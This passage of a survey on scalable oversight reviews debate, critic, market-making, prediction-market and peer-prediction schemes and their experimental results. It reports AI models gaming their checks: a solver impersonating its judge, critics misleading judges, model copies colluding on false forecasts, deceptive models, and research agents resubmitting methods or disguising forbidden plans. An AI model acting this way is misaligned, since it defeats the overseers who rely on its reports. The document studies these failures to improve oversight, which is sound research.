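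| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, could be chance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, could be chance | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge wrongly rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This reduction matters most when good answers are rare. If one answer in ten is correct and a judge approves 90% of the correct ones, cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 12% raises the share of approved answers that are correct from 33% to 45%.

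The critic gave the judge something specific to confirm, such as an input on which a program failed or a grid that broke the proposed rule, which a second consultant did not. On code, judges who heard two independent consultants still did worse than judges who heard a debate, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues did not run this comparison on ARC-AGI-2.

They identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked less when a critic was present.

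In every pairing, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at finding them, including the pairings where debate added nothing. Easier checking was therefore not enough to make debate useful. The claim that evaluation is easier than generation compares two abilities of one model, but the benefit of a critic depends on a difference between two models.

Five pairings are too few to confirm these conditions, so they remain a hypothesis. The conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the data cannot separate their effects. The pairings where debate helped were the most capable ones, so another possible explanation is that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use criticism at all.

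The successful judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who accepted the critic's verdicts without a judge would have done about as well in these experiments. The judge would matter if the critic were dishonest, because then its claims would need checking. The study shows that a judge can benefit from a better-informed critic, but it included no dishonest critics, so it doesn't measure how much protection the judge provides against a bad one.

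Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the full exchange reached the same verdict as judges who saw only the opening statements in 94–99% of cases. A single criticism takes less effort to produce than a debate and worked as well for scoring finished answers.

### Using debate as a training signal

Training is a harder test because the generator adapts to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one condition, the judge scored each solution unaided. In the debate condition, the model also learned to criticize solutions, and the critic was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

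When the judge worked alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers. Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between unaided judging and checking by a program.

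The difference at the peak is only two points, but without debate, accuracy fell after the peak. A developer without correct answers would not know when to stop, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than a two-point difference would indicate. Where correct answers exist, the program's score is better than debate, and Kenton and colleagues agree that developers should use it. Their experiment is meant to represent tasks that have no such program, and it remains unclear whether the result applies to those tasks.

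Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a length limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long criticisms, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. They think that without such limits, debate training teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default, although a short limit can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. They report that in a similar study by Wells and colleagues, which used easier problems, training improved the solver's accuracy but also taught the critic to mislead the judge with false criticisms.

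Rebuttals helped here only when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words. A reply from the solver then made the judge more accurate and the training more successful, but it did not help with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues may have found no benefit because their successful judges could check the criticism themselves, or because their debaters had not been trained against each other. In early training experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. A solver can adapt to what a fixed critic misses, so a critic that works well on finished answers may not be enough during training.

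### People who already believe the model

Human judges often know an AI system's answer before they start checking it. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple kinds of help could overcome this bias, using questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of questions.

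In one study, 192 people guessed the answers, talked to the model and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always believing the model. The opposing arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they helped people on questions the model got wrong.

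In the other study, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. They read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about twenty minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests GPT-4's answers added little to an online search.

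Research also made participants more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming those may have made the conclusion seem more reliable. Twenty minutes of extra checking can therefore make a judge worse at noticing errors. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped. Hiding the model's preferred answer from the judge might also reduce the bias, though Recchia and colleagues warn that judges may guess it.

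Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about people. They ran five experiments with 507 participants, using claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the main debate experiment, each participant chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a consultant who was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

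The gain of 16 points is the same size as the one in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The conclusions differ mainly because of the baselines. Recchia and colleagues asked whether people did better than they would have by believing a model that was usually right, while Carro and colleagues asked whether people improved on their own earlier answers, and their consultant was no more reliable than chance. Their participants also started below chance and ended at 57.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate clearly changed some mistaken beliefs, but it did not make people reliable judges.

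Combining several people's verdicts after the debate worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterward brought no further improvement. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, and Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern, with 94% accuracy on the judgments people were most sure of. Confidence seems to be a better guide to accuracy after people have heard both sides than after they have tried to verify one answer.

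### Why the AI judges improved less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The study's title describes the changes accurately, but after the debate all the AI judges except Gemma were still far more accurate than the people. They had already answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left fewer errors to correct and more right answers that could change to wrong ones.

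To make the comparison closer, the researchers also told AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. GPT-4o then improved by about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps an assigned belief may just be following instructions, unlike a person who rejects a good argument.

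Debate did not help weak judges in several of these studies. It made Gemma 7B less accurate in the 2024 tests and did not help Qwen3-4B in the code experiments. But model size cannot be the whole explanation, because debate helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers therefore have to measure whether debate helps for each combination of judge, debaters and task.

### Letting the models reach agreement

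If weak judges struggle to choose between opposing arguments, the models could try to settle the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the point on which their disagreement depended, exchange evidence about it and change their answers if persuaded. A judge then read the discussion. They compared this with a debate in which neither model could change its answer, using 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly.

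| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two consultants alone | 64.6% |

The judge was almost 30 points more accurate with debate than alone, because the unaided judge had to consider all the options, while the debate narrowed them to two, one of which was right by design. The arguments themselves added nothing on average, since a judge who flipped a coin between the debaters' answers would have scored 50%.

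Collaboration was more accurate, but the judge contributed little to this. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so the scheme was essentially as accurate as the answers the models agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and say that neither method is safe if they are not. This relocates oversight by the definition used here, because the judge has to trust the models instead of checking their answer. Even with honest models, developers who had tested the two consultants on a sample of questions with known answers could have achieved slightly higher accuracy by always using the more accurate one.

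The result also conflicts with the gains from critics on code and ARC-AGI-2. In those experiments, the judges were stronger, a critic could agree with a correct solution, and its objections were often easy to test. Jiang and colleagues' judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, had to choose between expert arguments on questions far beyond their ability. With more capable judges and one of the pairs of consultants, debate did better than collaboration by about 3 points.

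### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

A scheme that works with today's models might fail when the difference between the judge and the debaters grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this could happen. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is E_O and the other model's is E_M, the overseer's chance of winning is

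1 / (1 + 10^((E_M − E_O)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when its score equals its opponent's, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then measured how each model's score in a game depended on its general ability. As the measure of general ability, they used the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum ability, then rise steadily, and level off once a player could hardly improve.

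In debate, judges with greater general ability scored higher, but stronger debaters were no better at winning. In a game where one model hid malicious behavior in code and another looked for it, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The stronger attackers were more likely to produce changes that worked, but were no better at hiding them.

Engels and colleagues also considered supervising a strong model through a chain of intermediate models, each of which supervises the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. Suppose the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps has a 76% chance, so both succeed 58% of the time. A third step lowers the overall chance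 to 56%. If the game gives overseers no advantage, every added step lowers the chance of success.

Using the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates for a 400-point difference in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Picks the correct side |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Finds a hidden opponent in a group |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% | Finds malicious changes to a program |
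| Wargames | 9.4% | Stops an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario |

The estimate for debate is less than two points above chance. It is much higher than the estimates for the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. The debate estimate depends on straight lines fitted to models that were current in early 2025, so it is a rough guide at best.

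The finding that stronger debaters did not win more often may also be less reassuring than it seems. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult as the models improved, so more capable judges may have known more of the answers. But developers will use stronger models for harder work. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters improve and compare the same judges' accuracy with and without the debate at each level.

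## Market schemes: paying for beliefs before or without a known outcome

In a market scheme, AI models earn money, or a training reward that works like money, for stating probabilities that prove accurate, whereas debaters and critics earn their reward by convincing a judge. The verifier is settlement, which determines who gets paid. Many claims that developers want to check never settle, so some schemes try to work without a known outcome.

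### Paying for a better price

In a prediction market, the price of a claim lies between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q later receives

ln(q/p) if the claim is true, and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false

Suppose the claim is that a charge on drivers will cut a city's traffic by 10% within a year. The price is 0.5, and a trader moves it to 0.8. The trader gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the claim is true and loses 0.92 if it is false, because ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The trade makes money on average only if the claim is more than about 66% likely.

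Traders do best by moving the price to exactly what they believe. Someone who thinks the claim is 70% likely can expect to earn 0.082 by moving the price to 0.7, but only 0.054 by moving it to 0.8.

The organizer pays only for the overall improvement in the price. If a second trader moves it from 0.8 to 0.9 and the claim is true, the two together receive ln(0.8/0.5) + ln(0.9/0.8) = ln(0.9/0.5). A market that starts at 0.5 cannot cost the organizer more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people trade.

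What traders should report depends on what settles the bet. Traffic counters could settle it after a year. If an economist's twenty-minute review settles it instead, traders should predict the result of the review. A trader who is 90% sure the claim is true, but sees only a 30% chance that the economist will approve it, earns most by reporting 0.3.

### Predicting where a person's view will settle

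Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a scheme that settles on a person's opinion in *AI safety via market making* (2020). For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
2. A second model, the trader, writes the argument that it expects to change this prediction most.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
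4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

If the market maker's prediction in round t is pₜ, its penalty for that round is −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ), which is smallest when pₜ equals p*. The trader's reward is the size of the change it causes in the prediction, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

Suppose the question is whether a traffic report's forecast is sound, and the market maker's first prediction is 0.7. The trader points out that the report counts some journeys twice, and the prediction drops to 0.3, which earns the trader 0.4. The trader then shows that the double counting affects only a few roads. The prediction rises to 0.35, and the person, having read both arguments, also says 0.35. Training pushes the market maker to start near 0.35 on similar reports, which would leave the trader little to gain. After training, the developer discards the trader and uses only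 the market maker.

A stable prediction is supposed to mean that no further argument would change the person's mind. The person reads the arguments only during training, so the scheme saves labor the way a reward model does. It might also improve the person's judgment, because the trader looks for considerations the person would have missed.

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its reward in the current round. A trader that planned ahead could release information in small pieces to earn more in total. He thinks developers could enforce this myopia more easily than the kind debate needs, because a debater has to plan several steps ahead within one debate but not across debates, whereas in the market scheme any planning beyond the current step would be a warning sign.

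### How much the person can check

A commenter on the proposal argued that market making is weaker than debate, because a debate judge only has to pick the better of two arguments about a disputed point, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. In complexity-theory terms, this limits market making to NP, whereas debate reaches PSPACE.

Suppose a question depends on the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can keep halving the disputed list, as in the prime-counting debate, and reach a single number in about ten rounds. The trader in market making would need about a thousand arguments, because the person has no reason to believe a claim about the sum of half the list.

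Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions. Suppose the person accepts only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is the market maker's prediction for the first half plus its prediction for the second half.

If the market maker is wrong about a single number, the trader can correct it and collect a reward. So a market maker that leaves the trader nothing to gain must be right about lists of length one. It must then be right about lists of length two, since the trader could correct any error by citing the two correct halves, and so on for any length. Hubinger extended this argument to every problem that a computer can decide in finite time, a larger class than even debate with cross-examination covers.

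The commenter objected that the person would have to trust predictions they can't check, including the market maker's bad ones from early in training. Two errors could then support each other. The trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that belief by citing the subtraction.

Circular support is impossible if every argument relies only on simpler questions. Another participant suggested that people would trust predictions more on simpler cases, so correct answers would spread from those to harder ones. This seems plausible for sums, but as the same participant noted, many questions outside mathematics have no obvious simpler cases. A third commenter pointed out that a long chain of predictions is likely to contain at least one error, and training may then penalize the right answer.

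### A settled view can be false

Training might not reach the stable state. The first commenter gave an example with coins. In a version with 100 coins, 70 of them heads, the person can look at only one coin at a time and estimates the number of heads as those seen so far plus half of the unseen coins. If the market maker always predicts 70 and the trader always reveals every coin, the trader earns nothing. The trader could earn more by revealing a few coins at random, because the market maker can't predict which ones. After ten coins, the person's estimate would average 52, and an accurate market maker would have to predict that instead of 70.

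Hubinger replied that a trader that accounts for how its habits affect the market maker's predictions is not myopic in his sense. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce a trader that ignores this effect, but neither had an experiment to settle it.

Even a stable prediction can be wrong. Hubinger accepts that a person might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. One commenter imagined an argument that persuades the person to leave the room. The person's view is then stable only because they have stopped reading.

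Another asked what would happen if someone had asked such a system in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without settling it. A market maker trained on questions that settle within ten rounds would have to guess where a much longer discussion leads. Hubinger answered that its behavior would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

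Settling a market on a person's belief is therefore equivalent to settling it on the truth only if enough argument leads that person to the truth. A developer could test this for traffic reports by comparing the economists' final views with forty-hour checks, but no such comparison exists for the 1690 question.

### Market making between copies of one model

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with existing models. One copy of a model gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability. A second copy wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as much as possible, and the first copy judged again. The two copies repeated this until the first had made ten judgments, or stopped earlier if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. No person took part, and no model was trained on the payments. Gho and colleagues measured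 whether the first copy's final judgments were right more often than its initial ones.

They used 16 models from three families and five tests with known answers, covering common misconceptions, everyday reasoning and moral judgments. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1. Most of the success came from the Qwen models, which improved in 33 of 35 cases. The GPT and Llama models improved in only 25 of 45. These are the average changes over the five tests for each Qwen model:

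| Qwen model size (parameters) | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion | +5.6 |
| 4 billion | +10.5 |
| 8 billion | +14.0 |
| 14 billion | +8.3 |
| 32 billion | +4.0 |
| 235 billion | +6.5 |

Gho and colleagues think that the smallest models can't make good use of the arguments, while the largest already get most questions right. Some of the debate experiments suggested that arguments are useful over a similar range of model sizes.

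A model's first judgment is a weak baseline, however, because the full procedure uses many times as much computation. Letting one model reconsider its answer ten times without a trader would have been a fairer comparison. The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

The same model always played both roles, and Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies acted in good faith. The results therefore don't show what happens when the trader is much more capable than the market maker or tries to mislead it.

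### Paying against a later forecast

If no outcome will ever be available, the organizer can use a better-informed forecast in its place. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in the market itself. Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports one probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed chance. If the last forecast is r, a participant who moved the price from p to q receives

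r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A participant who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.33 if the last forecast is 0.9 and loses 0.08 if it is 0.6. The last few participants receive a flat fee because too few others come after them to provide a good standard for scoring them.

The last participant usually knows the most, having seen everyone else's forecast. But an earlier participant can profit by misleading the last one. In an example from the paper, the price starts at 0.5, the first participant has private information that supports either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second participant knows almost nothing. If the information supports 0.49 but the first participant reports 0.99, the second will believe it and also report about 0.99. The first participant earns about 0.64 more this way than by reporting truthfully.

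Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by requiring at least k further participants between a forecast and the one that settles it. With enough independent information in between, a lie has little effect on the last forecast. They prove a bound on how far a participant's expectation of the last forecast can differ from the participant's own belief. The bound is below one percentage point with 21 later clues if each private clue points the right way 80% of the time, and with 149 if each is right only 60% of the time.

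With a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. This result requires several assumptions:

- The participants are fully rational and care only about their average payment.
- They start from the same prior beliefs, and all know that they do.
- Different clues lead to different beliefs, so others can work out a participant's clue from the forecast.
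- Once the truth is given, one participant's clue carries no information about another's.
- Every clue is at least somewhat informative, and none is overwhelmingly strong.

Copies of one AI model might well share their prior beliefs, but they also tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the assumption of independent clues. Adding 149 copies would therefore provide far less evidence than adding 149 independent clues.

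The guarantee also doesn't rule out other equilibria. If everyone reports the same number whatever they know, nobody gains by being the only honest one. Everyone after the first participant then earns zero in market payments, so this equilibrium is less attractive than honesty. All participants could also swap "true" and "false" and earn as much as if they were honest. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such coordination extremely unlikely.

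Collusion may be more likely among copies of one model, especially if they share their winnings. If the market started at 0.5 and the honest final forecast was 0.6, it would pay a total of about 0.02. If the copies agreed to report 0.99 instead, it would pay about 0.64, whether or not the claim was true.

### Betting on claims that no observation can settle

Some claims have parts that can be tested, even though no observation could settle the whole claim. An example is the claim that, from some year onward, a city's air will always meet the legal limit. Observations can't prove this, because a dirty year could follow any run of clean ones, or refute it, because the lasting improvement could still start after any dirty year.

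If a claim can be neither verified nor falsified, it doesn't help to settle it on the evidence so far and keep updating. "Some whole number is at least as large as every other" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any limit, so this method would settle it as true every time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, prove that no computable payment rule can always converge to the right answer once claims contain four or more alternating layers of "some" and "every".

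The alternative turns the claim into a game. The holder of a bet on clean air names a starting year, say 2035, and an opponent then names a later year, say 2041. The bet pays $1 if the air meets the limit in 2041 and nothing otherwise. In the full version, players can name several options at once. The price of the bet is what traders will pay to play the holder's side.

In the theoretical market, every program that runs in polynomial time can eventually trade. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that each price converges, to 1 if some program has a strategy for the holder's side that beats every program on the other side, and to 0 in the reverse case. The theorem does not determine the limit if neither side has such a strategy, which can happen even when the claim is true.

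Collusion is less dangerous here than in a self-resolving market, because each game ends with an observable fact. If a group of traders kept the price of a winnable bet at 0.2, an outsider could buy it, win the games and take their money. A real market might not contain such an outsider, though the theoretical market always does. Playing one side may also take much more computation than playing the other, and the price would then partly reflect that difference.

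This method extends betting to claims that would otherwise never settle, but each game must still end with an observation. The traffic report's trade-off between shorter journeys and the cost to poorer drivers doesn't provide one.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction needs no observation at all. It scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely another participant's answer is, first alone and then after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is

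ln(probability after reading / probability before)

If the estimate rises from 10% to 30%, the answer scores ln 3, or about 1.10. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the answer scores about −0.69. The method averages these scores over all the other participants. An informed answer should help because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues show that honest answers form an equilibrium if everyone shares the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Another may pay as much, because if all participants distorted their answers in the same reversible way and the expert knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared prior beliefs when there are many participants and experts from the same population. Both theorems apply only to one participant lying alone, not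 to collusion.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

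The method was also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones that were over 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, it relies heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

A larger expert can make the method worse. These are the correlations between the scores and whether individual answers were correct:

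| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A developer therefore has to choose the expert carefully, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on tasks with known answers. The correlation they found between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the method worked best in subjects where developers can often check answers in other ways.

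Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest models once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. The deceivers only followed instructions to mislead, so models that coordinated on one false story could be harder to detect.

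### Selling information to a buyer who knows less

In a market, buyers can also pay for information that improves a decision. A buyer has to see the information to know what it is worth, but could then use it without paying. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a buyer who inspects information before paying can still overvalue it. Suppose a buyer is forecasting an event that seems 10% likely. The seller knows one fact that raises the probability to 40% and another that brings it back down to 20%. If the buyer values information by how much it seems to improve the forecast's expected logarithmic score, the first fact alone looks worth 0.31 and both together only 0.04, so the seller does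 better by leaving out the second. But given both facts, the 40% forecast the buyer paid for has an expected score about 0.05 worse than the original 10% forecast.

The proposed remedy is recursive inspection. Before the agent buys a piece of information, other sellers can offer it information about that purchase, then information about those offers, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent makes the deepest decision first and keeps everything it buys for all later decisions.

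Another example shows why the agent has to keep the information it uses to decide what to buy. A buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, another that rice is unhealthy, and a third, at the next level, that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the third fact only to decide which of the others to buy and then forgets it, the buyer avoids legumes and eats the rice. If the agent remembers it, the buyer can choose boiled legumes, the best option.

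Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would prefer this protocol to any other in which decisions can't use unpurchased offers. They also built a working server for such markets and designed a related reward for training AI models. The reward generalizes Hubinger's scheme, but they describe it as still imperfect.

The protocol helps only if someone offers the missing fact. If all the sellers are copies of one model and agree to leave it out, deeper inspection won't reveal it. Payment also depends on what the buyer wants after hearing the evidence, so verification still relies on the buyer's judgment.

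### What markets add when outcomes do arrive

The redundancy objection is strongest where outcomes can be checked quickly and easily. A developer with a good test suite can train a model on the test results and has little need for a market that predicts whether programs will pass.

A market can add an early estimate when outcomes are reliable but slow. The traffic claim has a price today, a year before the counters show whether it is true. A market can also pool information. If two models start at a probability of 0.5 and each has independent evidence that would justify 0.8 on its own, their combined evidence justifies 0.94. After the first model moves the price to 0.8, the second can infer the first one's evidence from the price and move it to 0.94.

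Markets can also use a small number of slow checks to reward accuracy on many reports. Suppose models trade on whether each of 1,000 traffic reports is sound, and the developer then picks 100 at random and spends forty hours checking each. Only the markets on those 100 reports pay out. The average payment per report is a tenth of what it would be if every report were checked, but the most profitable forecast stays the same. The 4,000 hours of checking therefore reward accuracy on all 1,000 reports, as long as no model knows in advance which ones the developer will pick. To show that the markets add value, their prices would have to be more accurate than the predictions of a model trained directly on the same 100 verdicts.

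### Whether a few testable claims can anchor the rest

Random checks can also prevent agents from coordinating on a false answer. Suppose every agent believes that a report has a 20% chance of being sound, but all answer 90%. If the organizer pays them only for agreeing with one another, no agent can gain by changing its answer.

Now suppose that a full check settles each claim with probability a, and the other agents' common report, x, settles it otherwise. If the agents' true belief is b, each one's most profitable report is

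ab + (1 − a)x

With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and x = 0.9, the best report is 0.83. Once everyone reports 0.83, the best report falls to about 0.77, then keeps falling toward 0.2. For any a above zero, the only report that agents have no reason to change is their true belief. If a is zero, every common report is equally stable.

In this simple model, a few testable claims can keep agents honest about the rest, but only if agents can't tell which claims are testable. An AI agent could easily tell that a claim about next year's traffic will be checked against the outcome and that a claim about whether poorer drivers are treated fairly won't be. It could then be honest about the first and coordinate with the other agents on a false answer to the second.

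Another possible anchor is a testable consequence of the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) give the example of whether Bob committed a crime. We may never learn this directly, but it affects whether evidence of wrongdoing will turn up, or whether office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. They leave open how to design a market for such claims.

The difficulty is in linking the claim to its consequences. Suppose a sound traffic model has an 80% chance of predicting the first year's traffic correctly and an unsound one has a 30% chance. If the market gives the report's first-year forecast a 55% chance of being correct, the report's traffic model is 50% likely to be sound. But if unsound models get the first year right half the time, the same market forecast implies only a 17% chance that the model is sound.

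A developer could estimate these rates from past reports that economists have checked in full. The market would then extend the economists' oversight to new reports, as long as they resemble the old ones. Without such past reports, someone has to judge how often a bad model makes a good first-year forecast, which may be as hard as judging the report.

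## Judging alignment research, where checking is expensive

Many researchers hope to use AI systems for alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains that learning to build superhuman AI safely may take a huge amount of work, and that there may be little time for it once AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. AI researchers could work faster and in far greater numbers than humans, but people would have to decide which of their results to trust. Critics think this decision is the bottleneck, because people who can't tell good alignment research from bad gain little from having more of it.

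### From benchmark scores to safety assessments

The cost of checking varies widely within alignment research. A developer who wants to know whether a new model will deceive its users might give AI agents any of these tasks:

| Task | Example of a result | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Run an experiment with a measured score | A training method improves the model's score on a deception test | Run the test again |
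| Interpret results | The score improved because the model became more honest, not because it learned to recognize tests | Run further experiments that could prove the interpretation wrong |
| Make a conceptual argument | A model trained this way would have no reason to deceive anyone | Think about it and argue |
| Assess overall safety | There is a 1% chance that the model is secretly deceptive | Weigh all the evidence, since no single test can settle it before release |

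Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. He calls work with a measured score "number go up" and compares most other experimental alignment research to normal science, such as biology. He is fairly optimistic about both, because people have a good record of judging science when experiments can settle disputes. Their record on conceptual questions is weaker, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy show. He considers a safety assessment partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

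### Methods that a benchmark can score

AI agents already do well on work with a measured score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe agents that reduced ten kinds of failure. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to improve a small model's scores on three to five safety tests. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents kept trying for up to two days. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On all seven failures for which human researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each, but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

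To protect the score, Chen and colleagues hid one test per failure from the agents and had a separate model read each method's code before it ran. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods from these 39 attempts became the reported method, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

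The redundancy objection is largely right about this kind of work. The developer can optimize against the tests directly, so debate or amplification adds little. Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' weak-to-strong methods than they would have needed to devise them.

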